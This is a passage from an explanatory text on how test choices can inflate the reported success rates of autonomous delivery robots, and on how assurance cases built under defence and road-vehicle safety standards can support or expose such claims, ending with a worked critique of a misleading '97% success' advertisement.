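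Importance sampling also needs a realistic q(x), which testers don't have for an attacker's choices. They can hold the attack fixed and estimate the failure rate over traffic, noise and faults, but the result then applies only to that attack.

### Choices that raise the number

A success rate can also mislead because of choices that testers make before, during or after the campaign.

Discarded runs are the easiest to check if the report gives their number. Suppose testers make 300 runs, discard 20 and count 266 successes among the other 280. The reported rate is 95%. If the disturbance caused all 20 discarded runs to end early, the rate is 266/300, or about 89%. If all 20 would have succeeded, it is just over 95%. Readers can use this range to bound the effect of the discarded runs even when the log doesn't show why each run ended.

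Engineers can also tune the software to the test. They might run 100 trips, study the failures, change the settings and run the same trips again. After several rounds, the robot may have improved on those trips without improving in general. The Department of Defense advises developers to use one set of data for training, a second for adjusting settings and a third, independent set for the final test. For vehicles, the final test also needs new routes, fault times and attacks, because changing only the random seed on an old route leaves much of the test unchanged.

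Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect even if nobody studies the failures. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 90%, and each makes 100 independent trips. There is about a 70% chance that at least one scores 95% or more. If the company publishes that score, its customers will probably see a lower rate in service. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of trips removes this bias.

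Comparing many conditions can also produce false alarms. If 20 disturbances have no effect and testers check each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears harmful, assuming independent tests. Testers can reduce this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which means checking each of the 20 at the 0.25% level. But this makes real effects easier to miss, and a missed danger can do more harm than a false alarm. In an early campaign, testers may prefer to keep the 5% level, treat every apparent effect as unconfirmed and repeat those conditions with new runs.

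Testers should also repeat the test that produced the lowest of many success rates. When each combination of conditions gets only a few runs, the lowest rate may be partly due to chance, so it tends to exaggerate the problem. Testers should report both the original result and the repeat, because publishing only the higher one would introduce a new bias.

### From test results to an assurance case

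Besides a success rate, someone who has to approve a robot needs reasons to believe that bench results predict performance on the street and that the tests cover the conditions the robot will meet. An assurance case presents these reasons as a claim about the system, the evidence for it and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

The Department of Defense recommends this method for military autonomous systems. Its guidebook is advisory and doesn't cover commercial systems, but the method works the same way for them. Developers start with a broad claim, such as that the system is safe, and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They also record and answer possible "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

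For the delivery robot, part of an assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of trips in heavy rain succeed | 299 clean bench runs | The runs used only ten routes |
| The bench predicts results on the street | Repeats on a closed course, including trips that went well | The real computer runs hotter and slower |
| Rain and lidar faults rarely coincide | Weather records and repair logs | Water causes the lidar faults |
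| An attacker within the threat model rarely succeeds | A new search against the final software | The attacker in the test didn't know about the defence |

In the worst case for the first defeater, the outcome would depend entirely on the route, and the 299 runs would count as only ten. Ten runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, instead of 99%. The engineers could answer the defeater by testing many more routes or by showing that the robot's performance hardly varies between them.

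The 95% confidence in the first row also accounts only for chance variation in the bench tests, so it doesn't apply to the whole assurance case. Confidence in the other rows depends partly on judgement, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case can be hard to calculate.

According to the guidebook, no single test method can supply enough evidence for a complete case. It recommends starting with cheap simulations and moving in stages to slower, more accurate tests. If the two disagree, the cause is usually a flaw in the assumptions or models behind the cheap simulations. Engineers should then correct the models and rerun those simulations. The guidebook also advises testers to assess each threat separately, the combined effects of different threats, and how those threats interact.

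Some of the evidence comes from analysis rather than test runs. The guidebook describes a hazard analysis, published by Bowers and Thomas in 2023, of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the required safety reviews, but before the flight tests the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

Engineers can also use an assurance case to plan their tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses briefing *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) works backward from the case to the arguments, evidence, measurements and finally instruments. If the delivery robot's case includes the claim that the robot never touches a pedestrian, the bench has to record contact. A campaign that logs only arrival times can't support that claim, no matter how many runs it includes.

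The main standards for road vehicles roughly match the three kinds of disturbance. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, such as a sensor's limits in fog, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Separate teams could easily follow these standards without testing a fault, noise and an attack in the same run. Under UL 4600, developers of autonomous products prepare a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Including an explicit claim about combinations in the safety case would expose that gap in testing.

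Systems still need testing after an assurance case has been made. The Department of Defense advises operators to keep monitoring and testing systems in service, because many failures with severe consequences are too rare to appear before deployment. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes assurance, which provides confidence, from a guarantee of complete safety.

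### "97% success under worst-case conditions"

Suppose a company uses these words to advertise its delivery robot. The test log behind the claim contains 320 bench runs:

| Condition | Runs | Discarded | Successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disturbance | 278 | 8 | 268 | 99.3% |
| Fault, noise and attack together | 42 | 12 | 23 | 76.7% |
| Total | 320 | 20 | 291 | 97.0% |

The 97% success rate covers all 300 valid runs, 270 of which had only one disturbance. If "worst-case conditions" means all three disturbances together, the relevant figure is the reported rate of about 77% in the second row.

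Counting 12 of the discarded runs as failures lowers the success rate under all three disturbances further, to 23/42, or 55%. In those 12 runs, the injected fault froze the robot's computer. The company was right to leave out the other eight, which had one disturbance each, because the simulator failed before the robot set off.

The company also counted all 23 on-time arrivals as successes, including five in which the robot touched an obstacle. If success means arriving on time without contact, the count is 18 of 42, or 43%, with a Wilson interval of 29% to 58%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 42 runs used six routes with seven runs each.

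The advertised test may not be "worst-case" because it reused an attack found by testing an earlier version of the software. The engineers had since changed the software to resist that attack but had not searched for a new one, so another attack could leave even fewer successes. The log also contains no information about how often the three disturbances would occur together in service.

A more accurate advertisement would say that the robot arrived on time without touching anything in 18 of 42 bench runs on six routes, with a hardware fault, sensor noise and an attack designed for an earlier version.
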